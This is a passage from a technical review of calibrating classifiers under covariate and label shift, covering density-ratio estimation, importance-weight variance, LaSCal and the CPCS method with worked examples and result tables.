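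They demonstrated the problem on two bell curves centred on the same point, with standard deviations of 1 and one millionth. The model had the right form and only one unknown parameter, yet 10,000 samples from each curve gave an estimate far from the truth. The divergence in this example is only about 13, so estimation can fail even when the divergence is below 20. The sample size had to grow exponentially for the error to fall linearly. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) attributes the difficulty to the shape of the loss, which becomes flatter around its minimum as the distributions differ more.

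Telescoping replaces one large ratio with a product of smaller ones. It constructs intermediate distributions $p_1,\dots,p_{m-1}$ between the source $p_0=p$ and the target $p_m=q$, and uses

$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}=\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}\cdot\frac{p_2(x)}{p_1(x)}\cdots\frac{p_m(x)}{p_{m-1}(x)}$$

A separate classifier estimates each factor. To get a ratio of one million in a single step, a classifier must output 0.999999, whereas six steps with a ratio of 10 each need outputs of only 0.91. Rhodes and colleagues made the intermediate data by blending random pairs of a source input $x_0$ and a target input $x_m$:

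$$x_k=\sqrt{1-\alpha_k^2}\;x_0+\alpha_k x_m$$

with $\alpha_k$ rising from 0 to 1. For discrete data, they swapped more and more of the coordinates instead. On the bell curves, telescoping recovered the ratio almost exactly from the same 10,000 samples.

Rhodes and colleagues applied the method to measuring dependence between variables, learning representations and modelling data distributions, but not to calibration. Its benefit for calibration is limited because estimating a huge ratio more accurately does not make it smaller. If the true weights of a handful of source examples are around a million, the fitted temperature will depend on those few examples. Where the domains do not overlap at all, no finite ratio exists. *Dequantified Diffusion-Schrödinger Bridge for Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) calls a near-absence of overlap a support chasm, and addresses it with randomised intermediate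 distributions that cover more of the space between the domains. These distributions do not add labelled examples, so a source that contains only photographs would still have no labelled sketches.

A ratio can also be unbounded without causing much trouble. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a source spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1 and a target with density $-\log x$. The ratio goes to infinity as $x$ approaches 0, but so slowly that the average squared weight is only 2. Park and colleagues' assumption of a finite upper bound excludes this case. Liu and colleagues assume only that the ratio, raised to some power greater than 2, has a finite average.

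They first estimate the relative density ratio, which compares the target with a mixture of both domains:

$$\phi(x)=\frac{q(x)}{(1-\alpha)\,p(x)+\alpha\,q(x)}=\frac{w(x)}{\alpha\,w(x)+1-\alpha}$$

The relative ratio can never exceed $1/\alpha$. Liu and colleagues then cap the estimate and convert it back to an ordinary weight of at most $D$, a limit that depends on the sample size. The cap is essential because converting back magnifies errors just as before. With $\alpha = 1/2$, the relative ratio is exactly twice the output of a balanced domain classifier, so weights of 99 and 999 correspond to relative ratios of 1.98 and 1.998. For regression with squared error, they prove that the resulting weights allow nearly the best possible rate of learning, provided there are enough unlabelled inputs.

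### Raw inputs, features or scores

According to *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025), reliable ratio estimation is infeasible for language-model prompts even with the best classifiers. Most practical methods therefore estimate the ratio on a smaller representation of the input, which can be learned features, such as the network's last hidden layer, or the classifier's output scores.

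Jiao and colleagues quantify how much lower dimension helps. For a ratio with smoothness $\beta$ (roughly, the number of derivatives it has) in $d$ dimensions, their bound on the error due to estimated weights shrinks like $m^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, where $m$ is the number of inputs. With $\beta = 2$, halving this bound takes 64 times as much data in 8 dimensions and about 17 billion times as much in 64 dimensions. These figures describe an upper bound, and the error on real data may fall faster.

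Features help even if the exact ratio is known. The weight of a feature vector $u=R(x)$ is the average weight of the source inputs that share it:

$$w_R(u)=\mathbb{E}_p\bigl[w(x)\mid R(x)=u\bigr]$$

Averaging removes variation that has nothing to do with the label. Suppose the target's photographs are darker but brightness says nothing about the object in them. Weights computed from raw pixels would favour dark source photographs, which would add noise without correcting anything. In a model that Jiao and colleagues analyse, each irrelevant variable that shifts by an amount $\tau$ multiplies the leading term of the excess loss by $1+\tau^2/3$. Ten such variables with $\tau = 0.9$ would make that term about 11 times as large. A feature map must discard information to remove this variation, because an invertible map leaves the ratio unchanged, as *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions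 with High Discrepancy* (2023) points out.

Jiao and colleagues also compared the options on six datasets, training a predictor on learned features each time. The average target accuracy was 77.8% without weights, 78.1% with weights estimated from the raw inputs and 82.3% with weights estimated from the features. However, when all methods started from pretrained networks, their full method was less accurate than every domain adaptation baseline on three of four object-recognition targets. The experiments did not measure calibration.

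Discarding information also requires the assumption that Pampari and Ermon's feature-based weights needed, that the label probabilities given the features are the same in both domains, $p(y\mid u)=q(y\mid u)$. Jiao and colleagues prove that this follows from covariate shift in the raw inputs if the features keep everything in the input that helps predict the label in the source domain. The last layer of a well-trained network may come close to meeting this condition, but it is not guaranteed to.

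The density ratio is easiest to estimate from scores, but scores are also the most demanding space in this respect. In the easy/hard example, every input has the same score, so all score-based weights equal 1 and weighting changes nothing. If accuracy depends only on the score, as in Afrin and Shihab's simulations, weights help only when the calibrator is too rigid to fit that relation.

Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, use scores differently, to weight the source examples without estimating a density ratio. The score of the true class is unknown for a target input, but the scores of all possible classes are known. From these they build two artificial distributions, for instance from the lowest and highest score of each input, and the true distribution must lie between them. They then choose the weights that minimise an upper bound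 on the coverage error. A variant they found to work well draws one set of labels at random and the other from the classifier's probabilities. The second set is accurate only if the classifier is calibrated on the target, so this variant loses its guarantee, although the weights can still help.

CPCS, the calibration method of Park and colleagues, changes the features themselves so that the two domains overlap more before it estimates the weights.

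### Weights for label shift

Under label shift, only the class frequencies change. The weight then depends on the class alone, $w_y=q(y)/p(y)$, which leaves $K$ numbers to estimate, one per class. The label shift assumption suits cases where the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. Every class in the target must also occur in the source.

The two assumptions give different corrections even for the same data. Liu and Guo (2026), in *Learning under Target Shift*, derive an identity that for $K$ classes becomes

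$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}=\sum_{y=1}^{K} w_y\,p(y\mid x)$$

Label shift therefore changes the input distribution, and a domain classifier will detect the change. But weights based on $x$ alone would be wrong, because the label probabilities for a given input also change. The identity shows that the input ratio never exceeds the largest class weight, so the ratio can be very large only if some class is much rarer in the source than in the target.

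Nobody can count target classes without labels, but the classifier's predictions provide an indirect count. Let $C_{ij}$ be the fraction of held-out source examples that the classifier assigns to class $i$ and that truly belong to class $j$, and let $\mu_i$ be the fraction of target inputs that it assigns to class $i$. Under label shift, the classifier makes each kind of mistake equally often within a class in both domains, so

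$$\sum_{j} C_{ij}\,w_j=\mu_i,\qquad\text{or}\qquad w=C^{-1}\mu$$

*Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) uses an example in which two classes are equally common in the source but make up 20% and 80% of the target. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of class 0 and 80% of class 1. It will assign 34% of target inputs to class 0 and 66% to class 1, and the equations are

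$$0.45\,w_0+0.10\,w_1=0.34,\qquad 0.05\,w_0+0.40\,w_1=0.66$$

The solution is $w_0=0.4$ and $w_1=1.6$, which are the true weights. This method does not need a calibrated classifier, but it becomes unstable if the classifier often confuses two classes, because the two classes' columns in $C$ are then nearly proportional.

The main alternative is an expectation–maximisation (EM) procedure. It starts with the source frequencies as its guess $\hat q(y)$ and repeats two steps. First it adjusts the classifier's probabilities on every target input to the current guess, and then it averages them to get a new guess:

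$$\hat q(y\mid x)=\frac{\hat q(y)\,p(y\mid x)/p(y)}{\sum_{k}\hat q(k)\,p(k\mid x)/p(k)},\qquad \hat q(y)\leftarrow\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\hat q(y\mid x'_j)$$

EM uses the whole probability vector, so every probability in it should be calibrated on the source. Temperature scaling alone may not achieve this, so *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) adds an offset for each class. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, report that EM with this kind of calibration outperformed the confusion-matrix methods in earlier comparisons.

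Their own method starts by assuming that the most confident target predictions are correct, then goes through the rest in order of confidence, updating the class frequencies after each one. It requires only the top class to be right, not the exact probabilities, and it estimated the frequencies more accurately than EM on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Both datasets are easy for modern networks, so the starting assumption is safer there than it would be on harder ones.

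If the labels are continuous instead of categorical, $w_y$ becomes a function and is much harder to estimate. Liu and Guo prove the first explicit error rates for estimating it with kernels. *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Lee, Ma and Zhao, 2025) refines an initial guess in stages.

Once the class weights are known, one can multiply each calibrated source probability by its class weight and rescale the results to sum to 1. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) shows that the best correction under label shift recalibrates for the source and then makes this adjustment for the shift. In the 20/80 example, a source probability of 0.5 for class 1 becomes 0.8. A probability of 0.3 becomes 0.63, which changes the predicted class, something temperature scaling cannot do.

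### LaSCal

*LaSCal* (Popordanoska, Radevski et al., 2024) uses class weights to estimate the calibration error on the target without target labels, then chooses the temperature that minimises the estimate. It uses classwise calibration error, which compares the predicted probability of every class, not only the top one, with how often that class occurs.

For a class $c$ and a bin of similar predicted probabilities, the estimated frequency of the class in the target is

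$$\frac{w_c\times(\text{fraction of source examples that are in the bin and in class }c)}{\text{fraction of target examples that are in the bin}}$$

The numerator is valid because, under label shift, the same proportion of class $c$ falls in the bin in both domains. Suppose 60 of 1,000 source examples belong to the class and fall in the bin, the class weight is 1.6, and 120 of 1,000 target examples fall in the bin. The estimated frequency is 1.6 × 0.06 / 0.12 = 0.80. If the average predicted probability in the bin is 0.70, the gap is 0.10. LaSCal sums the squared gaps over bins and classes, recomputing them for each candidate temperature.

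Popordanoska and colleagues tested an estimate of this kind on images of lymph-node tissue, with and without tumours. The source had five negative examples for each positive one, and they varied the target from that ratio to four positives for each negative. The estimates stayed close to the values computed with labels, though they became more variable as the shift grew. The estimate was too high with only 1,000 examples, and good accuracy required about 4,000.

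They then compared calibration methods on balanced targets. CPCS and TransCal assume covariate shift, and "EM" is the bias-corrected version. The table gives the classwise calibration error, multiplied by 100 and averaged over four networks:

| Data | Before | Source scaling | CPCS | TransCal | EM | LaSCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unbalanced source | 10.6 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
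| CIFAR-100, unbalanced source | 70.5 | 28.5 | 25.1 | 56.4 | 26.4 | 5.9 |
| Amazon reviews, star ratings | 19.2 | 6.1 | 4.0 | 10.3 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| iWildCam, wildlife photographs | 19.4 | 17.3 | 17.8 | 14.7 | 19.3 | 14.7 |

LaSCal beat source scaling on all four datasets, but its advantage over the best rival is large only on CIFAR-100, and that result should be treated with caution. Popordanoska and colleagues report that LaSCal produced much higher temperatures there than the other methods did, and they suspect a problem with the optimisation. A very high temperature gives each of the $K$ classes a probability close to $1/K$. On a balanced target this is perfectly calibrated class by class, but it makes the confidence useless, and the ECE of the top prediction would be large. The low error on CIFAR-100 may therefore partly reflect flattened probabilities. The log-loss would reveal this,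 because it also rewards sharpness.

On the other datasets, LaSCal and EM performed similarly, except on the wildlife photographs, where EM brought almost no improvement. Popordanoska and colleagues also tested LaSCal on photographs from new camera locations and reviews by new users, where the inputs changed along with the class frequencies. LaSCal still had a lower error than source scaling for every network, even though its assumption no longer held. It is least reliable for classes with few source examples, whose weights are the hardest to estimate.

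## Bias and variance of the weighted estimate

A temperature fitted on weighted source data can be wrong for the target because the weights are wrong, because a few labelled examples carry most of the weight, or because the assumptions behind the method fail. Let $\hat w$ be the estimated weights, computed from separate data. The error in the weighted loss is exactly the sum of three parts:

$$\frac1n\sum_i \hat w_i\ell_i-\mathbb{E}_q[\ell]=\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i \hat w_i\ell_i-\mathbb{E}_p[\hat w\,\ell]}_{\text{few examples}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_p[(\hat w-w)\,\ell]}_{\text{wrong weights}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_p[w\,\ell]-\mathbb{E}_q[\ell]}_{\text{failed assumptions}}$$

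More source labels reduce the error from having few examples, and more unlabelled inputs usually improve the weights, but neither, in any amount, corrects the error from a failed assumption. In the easy/hard example, where hard inputs make up 10% of the source and 60% of the target, the fitted confidence would still be too high if the classifier did worse on the target's hard inputs than on the source's.

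### Errors in the weights

CPCS, from Park and colleagues, and TransCal, from Wang and colleagues, rely on the same bound on the errors in the weights. Take a pool with equal numbers of inputs from the two domains. Let $g(x)$ be the true probability that an input $x$ comes from the source, and $\hat g(x)$ the domain classifier's estimate of it. Then $w=1/g-1$, and

$$w-\hat w=\frac1g-\frac1{\hat g}=\frac{\hat g-g}{g\,\hat g}$$

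Suppose that neither the true nor the estimated weights exceed $M$. Then $g$ and $\hat g$ are both at least $1/(M+1)$, so dividing by their product magnifies the classifier's error by at most $(M+1)^2$. Squaring and averaging over the source gives

$$\mathbb{E}_p\bigl[(w-\hat w)^2\bigr]\le (M+1)^4\;\mathbb{E}_p\bigl[(g-\hat g)^2\bigr]$$

With $M=10$, the factor is $11^4$ = 14,641. Park and colleagues measure the classifier's error over the pooled data instead of the source data, which adds a factor of 2.

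The limit on the weights has to hold for the estimated weights too. Wang and colleagues state it only for the true weights, while Park and colleagues also impose it on the domain classifier. If $g$ is 0.1 and $\hat g$ is 0.001, the true weight is 9 and the estimated weight is 999. The classifier's error is less than 0.1, but the error in the weight is 990, a hundred times what the bound with $M=9$ would allow.

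The bound is very loose. The factor of 14,641 applies only where both weights are close to 10, and the true weights average 1 over the source, so at most a tenth of the source can have a weight of 10. If the domain classifier makes small errors of the same size everywhere, the factor is at most about 1,465. Two sets of weights that lie between 0 and 10 and average 1 cannot have a mean squared difference above 20, so the bound is uninformative unless the typical error in $\hat g$ is below about 0.037, which is hard for a domain classifier to achieve.

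The effect on calibration can be even smaller. Suppose the domain classifier in the easy/hard example overstates the source probability by 0.02 on every input. The weights become 0.404 and 5.14 instead of 0.444 and 6, and their mean squared error is 0.075, well below the bound of 0.96. The fitted confidence depends only on the ratio of the weights, and both weights are too low, so it moves only from 0.74 to 0.745.

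To get from the weights to the loss, both papers use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}_p[(\hat w-w)\,\ell]\bigr|\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_p[(\hat w-w)^2]\;\mathbb{E}_p[\ell^2]}\le\tfrac12\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_p[(\hat w-w)^2]+\mathbb{E}_p[\ell^2]\Bigr)$$

The last step is valid but loosens the bound. With exact weights, the true bias and the square root are both zero, but half the average squared loss remains on the right-hand side. Park and colleagues also take the squared error of a prediction to be at most 1, although a fully confident mistake has a squared error of 2, so their constants need a small correction. The bound does show that errors in the weights can grow very quickly with $M$, but it is not useful for estimating how large they are.

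### Few effective examples

Even exact weights make an estimate noisier, because some source labels then count for very little. *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures* (2016) defines the effective sample size as the number of target examples that would estimate an average as precisely as the $n$ weighted ones do. We cannot compute this without target labels, so most people use an approximation that needs only the weights:

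$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{n}{1+\operatorname{Var}(w)}$$

The second form holds when the weights average 1, and *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) proves an equivalent form. In the easy/hard example, the 1,000 weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to 3,778, so the effective sample size of the 1,000 source labels is about 265. If 999 examples have weight 1 and one has weight 999, the effective sample size is about four.

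The approximation goes back to a 1992 report by Kong. According to *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018), its assumptions are unrealistic even in toy examples. One weakness is that it ignores the loss. In the easy/hard example, the hard inputs have the largest weights and the least predictable outcomes. For the classifier's target accuracy, calculating the variance directly gives an effective size of about 202 instead of 265. *A Survey of Monte Carlo Methods for Parameter Estimation* (2021) also lists a more conservative formula, the total weight divided by the largest weight, which gives 167.

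A more serious weakness is that the formula only covers the examples in the sample. Suppose hard inputs made up 0.1% of the source instead of 10%. A sample of 1,000 would then contain no hard inputs 37% of the time. All the weights would be equal, and the formula would give an effective size of 1,000 for a sample that contains no information about 60% of the target. As with missing overlap, the average weight before rescaling would reveal the gap, because it would be 0.4 instead of the expected 1.

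Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (2010), relate the variance to a measure of how far apart the domains are, the Rényi divergence. In exponential form, it is

$$d_{\alpha}(q\,\|\,p)=\Bigl[\sum_x \frac{q(x)^{\alpha}}{p(x)^{\alpha-1}}\Bigr]^{\frac{1}{\alpha-1}}$$

For $\alpha=2$ this is the average squared weight over the source, so exact weights have variance $d_2-1$ and the effective sample size is about $n/d_2$. For a loss between 0 and 1 with target average $R$, they prove that

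$$\operatorname{Var}_p[w\,\ell]\le d_{\alpha+1}(q\,\|\,p)\,R^{\,1-1/\alpha}-R^2$$

In the easy/hard example, let the loss be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so that $R=0.26$. The bound is 3.71 with $\alpha=1$. As $\alpha$ grows, $d_{\alpha+1}$ approaches the largest weight, 6, and the bound falls to 1.49. The true variance is 1.38, so the bound can be quite tight. Pampari and Ermon apply the bound to their calibration loss, but the log-loss can exceed 1, so one would first have to divide the loss by its largest possible value.

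The Rényi divergence also helps to tell harmless unbounded weights from harmful ones. Cosma Shalizi's *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) considers two normal distributions with the same standard deviation and slightly different means. The ratio grows without limit in one tail, but such inputs are rare under both distributions. If the means are $k$ standard deviations apart, $d_2=e^{k^2}$, so a thousand source labels are worth 998 at Shalizi's value of $k=0.05$ and 779 at $k=0.5$. But $d_2$ multiplies across independent features, so a shift of half a standard deviation in each of 20 features leaves the thousand labels worth about seven. Weighting on many features can therefore fail even if each feature has changed only a little.

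A difference in spread can be worse. Cortes and colleagues show that $d_2$ is infinite for bell curves if the target's standard deviation is at least $\sqrt2$ times the source's. They tested both sides of this threshold on a two-dimensional classification problem with exact weights. When the source's standard deviation was 0.75 times the target's, just inside the threshold, weighted learning succeeded fairly quickly. At 0.3 times, the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training examples. More data helps little in such cases because the largest weight grows with the sample size $n$. With standard deviations of 1 for the source and 10 for the target, it grows almost in proportion to $n$.

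### What the remedies cost

The usual remedies are to normalise the weights, clip them, flatten them or add a control variate. Pampari and Ermon mention the first three but used only normalisation in their tests on real images, so their mixed results there came from weights with no upper limit.

Normalising means dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. If a sample contains too many hard inputs, the sum is also too large, so dividing by it cancels part of the error. With 1,000 labels in the easy/hard example, normalising lowers the standard error of the estimated target accuracy from 4.2 to 3.1 percentage points and adds a bias of only about 0.05 points. It doesn't change the relative weights, so a single enormous weight still dominates the estimate and the fitted temperature stays the same.

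A control variate uses a second quantity $t$ whose true average $\tau$ we know. If $u$ is the estimate we want, the corrected estimate is $u^*=u+\eta(t-\tau)$, with variance

$$\operatorname{Var}[u^*]=\operatorname{Var}[u]+2\eta\operatorname{Cov}(u,t)+\eta^2\operatorname{Var}[t]$$

The best choice is $\eta=-\operatorname{Cov}(u,t)/\operatorname{Var}[t]$, which gives a variance of $(1-\rho^2)\operatorname{Var}[u]$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $u$ and $t$. The average weight is a natural choice for $t$ because its true value is 1. In the easy/hard example $\rho$ is 0.71, so the variance roughly halves and the standard error falls from 4.2 to 3.0 points, hardly better than normalising. The remaining error comes from estimating the accuracy on hard inputs from about 100 labels, and no correction based on the weights can add more labels. The value of $\tau$ must also be right. If the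 true average of the weights is not 1, a correction that assumes it is 1 biases the estimate, and more data does not remove that bias.

Clipping and flattening change the relative weights, so they reduce the variance at the cost of bias. Clipping replaces every weight above a threshold with the threshold. Flattening replaces $w$ with $w^{\lambda}$ for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the weights and 0 makes them all equal. TransCal uses flattening together with control variates. With 1,000 source labels in the easy/hard example, where the correct confidence is 0.74, the options compare as follows:

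| Weights | Easy, hard | Effective size | Fitted confidence | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.44, 6 | 265 | 0.74 | 0 | 3.1 |
| Clipped at 3 | 0.44, 3 | 455 | 0.80 | 6.0 | 2.3 |
| Flattened, λ = 0.5 | 0.67, 2.45 | 714 | 0.85 | 10.9 | 1.7 |
| Equal | 1, 1 | 1,000 | 0.915 | 17.5 | 0.9 |

Flattening raises the effective share from 26% to 71%, but here it reduces the standard error by only 1.4 points while adding 10.9 points of bias. As the sample grows, the standard error shrinks and the bias stays the same. By the same large-sample approximation, clipping at 3 does better than exact weights only with fewer than about 110 source labels. Flattening with $\lambda=0.5$ does better only with fewer than about 60, and a sample of 60 would contain about six hard inputs. A high effective sample size is therefore not a goal in itself, since equal weights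 always give the highest one regardless of bias.

These calculations assume exact weights. Both remedies are much easier to justify when the large weights are errors. Temperature scaling the domain classifier flattens the weights with $\lambda=1/T$. If the classifier's logits were twice as large as they should be, the weights in the example would be 0.20 and 36, and the fitted confidence would be 0.62. Flattening with $\lambda=0.5$ would restore the exact weights and the correct confidence of 0.74. Calibrating the domain classifier finds this $\lambda$, and flattening further adds bias in order to reduce variance.

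Wang and colleagues justify flattening differently, arguing that it lowers $M$ and so tightens the $(M+1)^4$ bound. This argument is weak because $M$ must also bound the true weights, which flattening does not change, and because flattening exact weights biases an otherwise unbiased estimate. They prefer flattening to clipping because a good clipping threshold depends on the task and is hard to set in advance.

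Liu and colleagues give a rule for the threshold, which should rise slowly with the number of unlabelled inputs, $n$. If the density ratio is moderately smooth and its eighth power has a finite average, their threshold grows like $n^{1/12}$ and their bound on the error of the weights shrinks like $n^{-1/6}$, so halving the bound takes 64 times as much data. If no power above the fourth has a finite average, the bound does not shrink. They list the bias from truncation as an open problem.

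Cortes and colleagues tested clipping on their own problem, with the source's standard deviation at 0.75 times the target's. Clipping made no difference until they clipped the largest 1% of the weights, and then it made the results worse. They expect clipping to help less when large weights are real than when they come from estimation error. They got better results by sorting the examples by weight, dividing them into groups and giving every example its group's average weight. The weights are all equal if there is only one group and unchanged if each example has its own. When they chose the number of groups by cross-validation, learning needed fewer examples than with exact weights.

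### Tests with known weights

Pampari and Ermon separated these errors in tests where they knew the exact weights. They took two classes at a time from CIFAR-10, trained a small network on one mixture of the two and tested it on another. A class that made up 20% of the source and 80% of the target had a weight of 4, and the other class had a weight of 0.25. They averaged the ECE over ten random splits. The effective share in the table follows from the class ratios.

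| Class ratio, source to target | Effective share | ECE before (%) | Source (%) | Weighted (%) | Oracle (%) | Recovered share, source | Recovered share, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:4 to 4:1 | 31% | 13.4 | 12.4 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 9% | 97% |
| 5:1 to 1:3 | 29% | 14.2 | 14.4 | 3.0 | 2.9 | −2% | 99% |
| 2:3 to 5:1 | 56% | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 54% | 100% |
| 2:5 to 3:4 | 91% | 1.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 86% | 100% |

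With exact weights, the method removed nearly all of the removable error, even when the effective sample size was less than a third of the number of labels. Source scaling removed almost none of it on the two large shifts. The last two rows are less informative because the oracle removed less than 1.5 points.

Pampari and Ermon describe these tests as covariate shift, but they are label shift, because only the class frequencies change. The weights used in the tests depend on the label, whereas a domain classifier takes only the image as input. It would therefore give different weights to ambiguous images, which matter a great deal for calibration. The tests show that exact weights work, but not that a domain classifier could have estimated them.

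They then varied one condition at a time. First they fixed the source ratio at 8:1 and moved the target further from it. The gap between source scaling and the oracle widened, while weighted scaling stayed level with the oracle. When they reduced the number of validation examples, weighted scaling could do worse than source scaling. The same would happen in the easy/hard example with fewer than about 30 labels, because weighting would add more error from noise than it removes from bias. Finally, they added random noise to the exact weights. With enough noise, weighted scaling was worse than no calibration at all.

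Noisy weights harm calibration most when few source examples are relevant to the target. Park and colleagues ran CPCS ten times with MNIST as the source. The estimated weights varied greatly from run to run, and more when the target was USPS than when it was SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers. But the ECE varied less on USPS, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points compared with 5.6 on SVHN. Park and colleagues' explanation is that many MNIST digits are relevant to USPS, so the errors in their weights average out, while very few are relevant to SVHN.

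## CPCS: weighting combined with aligned features

Weighting works poorly when few source examples resemble the target. To increase the resemblance, Park and colleagues first train new features in which the two domains look alike, then estimate the weights and fit the temperature. Later papers call this method CPCS, after the title *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift*.

### The theorem

CPCS rests on an upper bound for the calibration error on the target. Let $\hat f(x)$ be the vector of predicted probabilities and $\mathbf y$ the vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. Entry $k$ of $c(x)$ is how often class $k$ is correct among the target inputs that receive the same probability for $k$ as $x$ does. In a pool $r$ with equal numbers of inputs from both domains, let $s$ be 1 for source inputs and 0 for target inputs. As before, $g(x)$ is the true probability that $x$ comes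 from the source, and $\hat g(x)$ is the domain classifier's estimate. If no true or estimated weight exceeds $M$, Theorem 1 gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q\|\hat f-c\|^2\;\le\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_p\Bigl[\|\hat f-\mathbf y\|^2\Bigl(\frac{1}{\hat g}-\frac12\Bigr)\Bigr]}_{\text{weighted source error}}+\lambda\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_r\bigl[(\hat g-s)^2\bigr]}_{\text{domain classifier's error}}-\lambda\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_r\bigl[(g-s)^2\bigr]}_{\text{unavoidable error}}$$

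with $\lambda=(M+1)^4$. The first term is the squared error of the predictions on labelled source data, with more weight on examples that resemble the target. The second is the domain classifier's squared error in telling the domains apart, and the third is the error that even a perfect domain classifier would make. The difference between the last two measures how wrong the weights can be. The factor $\lambda$ can be very large, but its size doesn't affect the fitted temperature, because Park and colleagues minimise the first two terms separately and only the first depends on $T$.

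The proof replaces the calibration error with the larger Brier score, rewrites the target's Brier score as a weighted source average, and adds the bound on errors in the weights. This last step also adds half of the unweighted source loss to the weighted one, because $1/\hat g = 1+\hat w$ makes the factor in the theorem's first term $\hat w+\tfrac12$ instead of $\hat w$. In the easy/hard example, minimising the theorem's loss with exact weights gives a confidence of 0.80 instead of the correct 0.74. With the corrected constant for squared errors above 1, the factor becomes $\hat w+1$ and the confidence 0.83. Implementations should therefore use $\hat w$ itself instead of the theorem's factor.

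Because the Brier score also depends on sharpness, the loss mixes calibration with accuracy. This matters little when only $T$ varies. In a binary problem, changing the temperature never merges or splits groups of inputs with the same forecast, so sharpness stays constant and only the calibration part changes. With more classes, this is only approximately true. But the minimised loss is not an estimate of the calibration error. In the easy/hard example with exact weights and a confidence of 0.74, the true calibration error is zero and the bound is 0.49. The loss also can't be used to determine which of two sets of features gives better calibration, since the set with the lower loss may just predict the labels better.

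### The algorithm

The theorem requires bounded importance weights, and Park and colleagues describe their feature learning as a heuristic to encourage this. The full procedure starts with a trained classifier and feeds the outputs of its second-to-last layer into a small new network.

1. Train a feature map $\psi$ on these inputs, together with a label predictor and a domain classifier. The label predictor learns from source labels, and the domain classifier learns to separate the domains. The updates to $\psi$ lower the label predictor's loss but raise the domain classifier's loss.
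2. Freeze $\psi$ and retrain the domain classifier on the finished features.
3. Calibrate the domain classifier with its own temperature and convert its outputs into weights.
4. Fit the temperature $T$ of the label predictor by minimising the weighted squared error on held-out source examples.
5. For each target input, keep the class that the original classifier predicts, and use the new label predictor's probability for that class as the confidence.

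Step 1 is adversarial feature alignment, the technique behind the widely used domain-adversarial neural network (DANN). With features $z$, methods of this kind approximately solve

$$\min\;\text{source error}+\alpha\, d\bigl(p(z),q(z)\bigr)$$

where $d$ is a distance between the two feature distributions and $\alpha$ sets its importance. The domain classifier supplies the estimate of $d$: the worse it performs, the closer the distributions appear to be. Step 2 is useful because the features keep changing during step 1, so the domain classifier is always partly out of date. Park and colleagues found that retraining gave better weights.

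Feature alignment and weighting in CPCS both address the difference between the source and target domains, so the weights correct only the difference that remains after alignment. If alignment were perfect, the retrained domain classifier would output 1/2 for every input, all the weights would be 1, and step 4 would be ordinary source scaling.

Step 5 makes CPCS more than a form of temperature scaling. The predicted classes stay the same, but the confidence comes from a second network, which can rank the predictions differently from the first. Step 5 also adds compute, since every new target domain requires a new round of adversarial training.

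### Results on digits and office objects

Park and colleagues tested the method on the digit datasets MNIST, USPS and SVHN and on Office-31. They did not fit an oracle, so we cannot calculate recovered shares. The table gives the target ECE in percent, with the standard deviation over ten runs where it exceeds 0.01 points.

| Source to target | Accuracy (%) | Before | Source scaling | Weighting alone | Alignment alone | Both (CPCS) |
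|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS to MNIST | 52.6 | 42.4 | 36.9 | 7.7 ± 1.8 | 17.1 ± 1.0 | 10.6 ± 4.7 |
| MNIST to USPS | 77.5 | 21.3 | 12.2 | 15.9 ± 1.4 | 11.5 ± 1.4 | 10.9 ± 1.5 |
| SVHN to MNIST | 65.9 | 33.9 | 28.6 | 26.1 ± 0.5 | 23.4 ± 0.4 | 21.6 ± 5.4 |
| MNIST to SVHN | 29.6 | 60.0 | 10.3 | 25.5 ± 9.0 | 3.9 ± 2.0 | 8.6 ± 5.6 |
| Amazon to webcam | 38.3 | 43.8 | 26.7 | 21.8 ± 1.2 | 17.3 ± 2.3 | 13.5 ± 1.6 |
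| DSLR to Amazon | 30.0 | 35.1 | 66.2 | 65.9 | 21.4 ± 3.2 | 21.3 ± 2.8 |
| Webcam to Amazon | 42.0 | 27.5 | 54.6 | 54.2 | 25.2 ± 1.4 | 19.9 ± 6.5 |

CPCS had the lowest error on five of the seven tasks and the second lowest on the other two. It also reduced calibration error when there was no shift. With MNIST as both source and target, its ECE was 0.21%, compared with 0.83% without calibration and 0.18% for source scaling.

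Alignment accounted for most of the drop in ECE. Averaged over the seven tasks, the ECE was 33.6% with source scaling, 31.0% with weighting alone, 17.1% with alignment alone and 15.2% with both. Adding weights to the aligned features lowered the ECE by 3.8 to 6.5 points on three tasks and by less than 2 points on three others, but raised it by almost 5 points on the transfer from MNIST to SVHN.

Weighting without alignment had very uneven results. It worked best from USPS to MNIST, where Park and colleagues suggest that the target is similar to the source but more varied. From MNIST to USPS, it gave a higher error than source scaling, and from MNIST to SVHN it more than doubled the error.

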